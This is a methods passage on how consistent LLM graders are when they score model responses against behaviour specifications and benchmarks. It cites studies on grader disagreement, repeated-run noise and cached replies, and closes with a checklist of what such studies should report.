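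### Graders of written behaviour standards

AI companies publish specifications for how their models should behave, and researchers use model graders to check responses against them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between competing values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

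Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded 5,000 responses from OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. The graders could call a response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers treated the last two as problematic. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

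Two moderators with identical views agreed on 68% of verdicts in the example above, about as often as Claude and o3 did. The graders' agreement with each other doesn't show how much of the remaining 32.5% comes from different readings of the specification. That depends on how often each grader would change its own verdict:

| If each grader changed this share of its verdicts on a second pass | Disagreement between Claude and o3 due to settled differences |
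|---|---|
| 0% | 32.5 points |
| 10% | 22.5 points |
| 20% | 12.5 points |
| 30% | 2.5 points |

Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more of the same 5,000 responses than o3. Random variation would almost never produce a gap that large, so at least some of the difference is settled. But a gap of that size guarantees a settled part of only 0.126², or 1.6 points. The rest could be any mixture of settled views and noise.

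Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations, not oversights. One response offered a homeschooling parent a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 explained in its written reasoning that the response was acceptable because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude counted the omission as a failure of accuracy. Both interpretations are plausible, but an explanation from one pass doesn't show that the grader would interpret the response the same way again.

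Running each grader ten times on this response would help the specification's authors decide what to do. If o3 accepted the response every time and Claude rejected it every time, the authors would have to choose between two consistent readings. If each grader split its verdicts, a vote would select that grader's more common reading, but the authors might still want to clarify the text, since neither grader would be interpreting it consistently.

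The study's main finding holds even if the graders are inconsistent. When OpenAI's models gave very different responses to a request, a majority of graders flagged all five models' responses 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the responses were similar. If every majority verdict were an independent coin toss, all five would fail together only about 3% of the time. Something about those requests or the specification must therefore cause many of the joint failures.

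A looser rule is much more sensitive to noise. If one grader's objection is enough to flag a response, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Suppose three graders each wrongly flag a compliant response at random 10% of the time. A majority would flag it 3% of the time, but at least one grader would flag it 27% of the time.

Such a study could measure self-agreement by having all three graders judge 500 of the 5,000 responses a second time, which would add only 1,500 calls to the original 15,000. If 15% of a grader's verdicts changed, that sample would be large enough to estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points.

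### Steady totals and unsteady single scores

Random variation affects an average over many cases less than it affects a single case. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for a German benchmark that compares 39 language models on public-sector work such as summarising documents and answering questions. They sampled 200 instances per task and had GPT-4o Mini grade each ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

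On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for the same instance had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being graded. The 95% confidence intervals for the overall averages were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Independent errors would produce intervals of roughly this width. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the average of 200 instances has a standard error of 0.05 / √200, or 0.0035, which gives an interval about 0.014 wide.

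For a single answer, the corresponding interval is about 0.2 wide. Suppose an office sends an automated answer to a citizen only if it scores at least 0.80. If the errors are roughly normal, an answer whose long-run average is 0.85 would score below 0.80 on about 16% of passes.

Even the averages aren't precise enough to separate models with similar scores. Dalerci and colleagues note that the intervals around these averages are about as wide as typical gaps between neighbouring models, and recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

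Averaging over more instances also doesn't remove the differences between graders. When Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 graded the same answers as GPT-4o Mini, the standard deviation between graders was 0.100 to 0.221. That was about 2 to 4 times the standard deviation within one grader, and the variance was about 5 to 17 times as large. The paper mislabels the 2 to 4 figures as ratios of variances. On faithfulness to the source, Mistral's average was 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's was 0.823, a gap several times wider than the interval from repeated grading.

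Random errors can bias totals based on labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses break a rule, and a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. It will flag 45 of the violations and 95 of the compliant responses, for a total of 140. A second run will give a similar total, so the wrong figure will look reliable. Taking the majority verdict from three passes on each response would lower the total to about 75, but averaging the totals from three runs would leave it at 140.

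### What a study should report

Anand audited recent papers that use a model grader to compare systems and found that about 20% report whether the evaluation was repeated. (The text gives the number of papers behind this figure as 227, but a table caption gives 92.) About 91% name the grader, 39% give its exact version, 46% report any uncertainty and 16% control the order of answers.

Anand's own experiment shows why reporting repeated runs may not be enough. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned an identical stored reply, so the grader's noise appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem because the log recorded an identifier for each response.

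A study that reports a reliability coefficient also needs to describe its cases. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists, then calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and error-free verdicts, so it showed almost nothing about the grader. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

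Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu could calculate these rates for only 180 of the 210 answers, because the replies for the other 30 didn't yield a full set of verdicts. All 30 came from three questions, and such gaps can bias a result if the missing cases are unusual.

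| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Number of cases, raters and passes, and how the cases were chosen | Hard cases lower self-agreement, and some measures change with the number of passes |
| Time between human passes, and whether raters could see earlier verdicts | Memory makes people look steadier, while a long wait leaves room for real changes of view |
| Exact model version, dates, temperature and reasoning settings | A different setting or an update can change how often verdicts repeat |
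| Full instructions, any rewordings, and whether the order of answers was fixed | Repeats of one prompt measure only run-to-run noise, and shuffling adds order effects |
| Whether replies could come from a cache, and how the researchers checked | Stored copies agree perfectly without a new judgement |
| Unreadable or missing replies, by type of case | Dropping difficult cases can make a grader look more consistent |
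| Pairwise disagreement for each rater, with an interval and the counts of each verdict | Readers can compare studies with different numbers of passes and calculate kappa themselves |
| Agreement between raters, beside each rater's self-agreement | The gap between them shows how much disagreement comes from settled views |
| Variance components and the spread of scores, if the verdicts are scores | Readers can tell whether more raters or more passes would help, and whether similar cases lowered the reliability |
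| False acceptances and false rejections against a trusted reference | A grader can repeat the same mistake on every pass |
| The verdict from every pass on every case | Readers can see whether changes are concentrated in a few cases and test other explanations |
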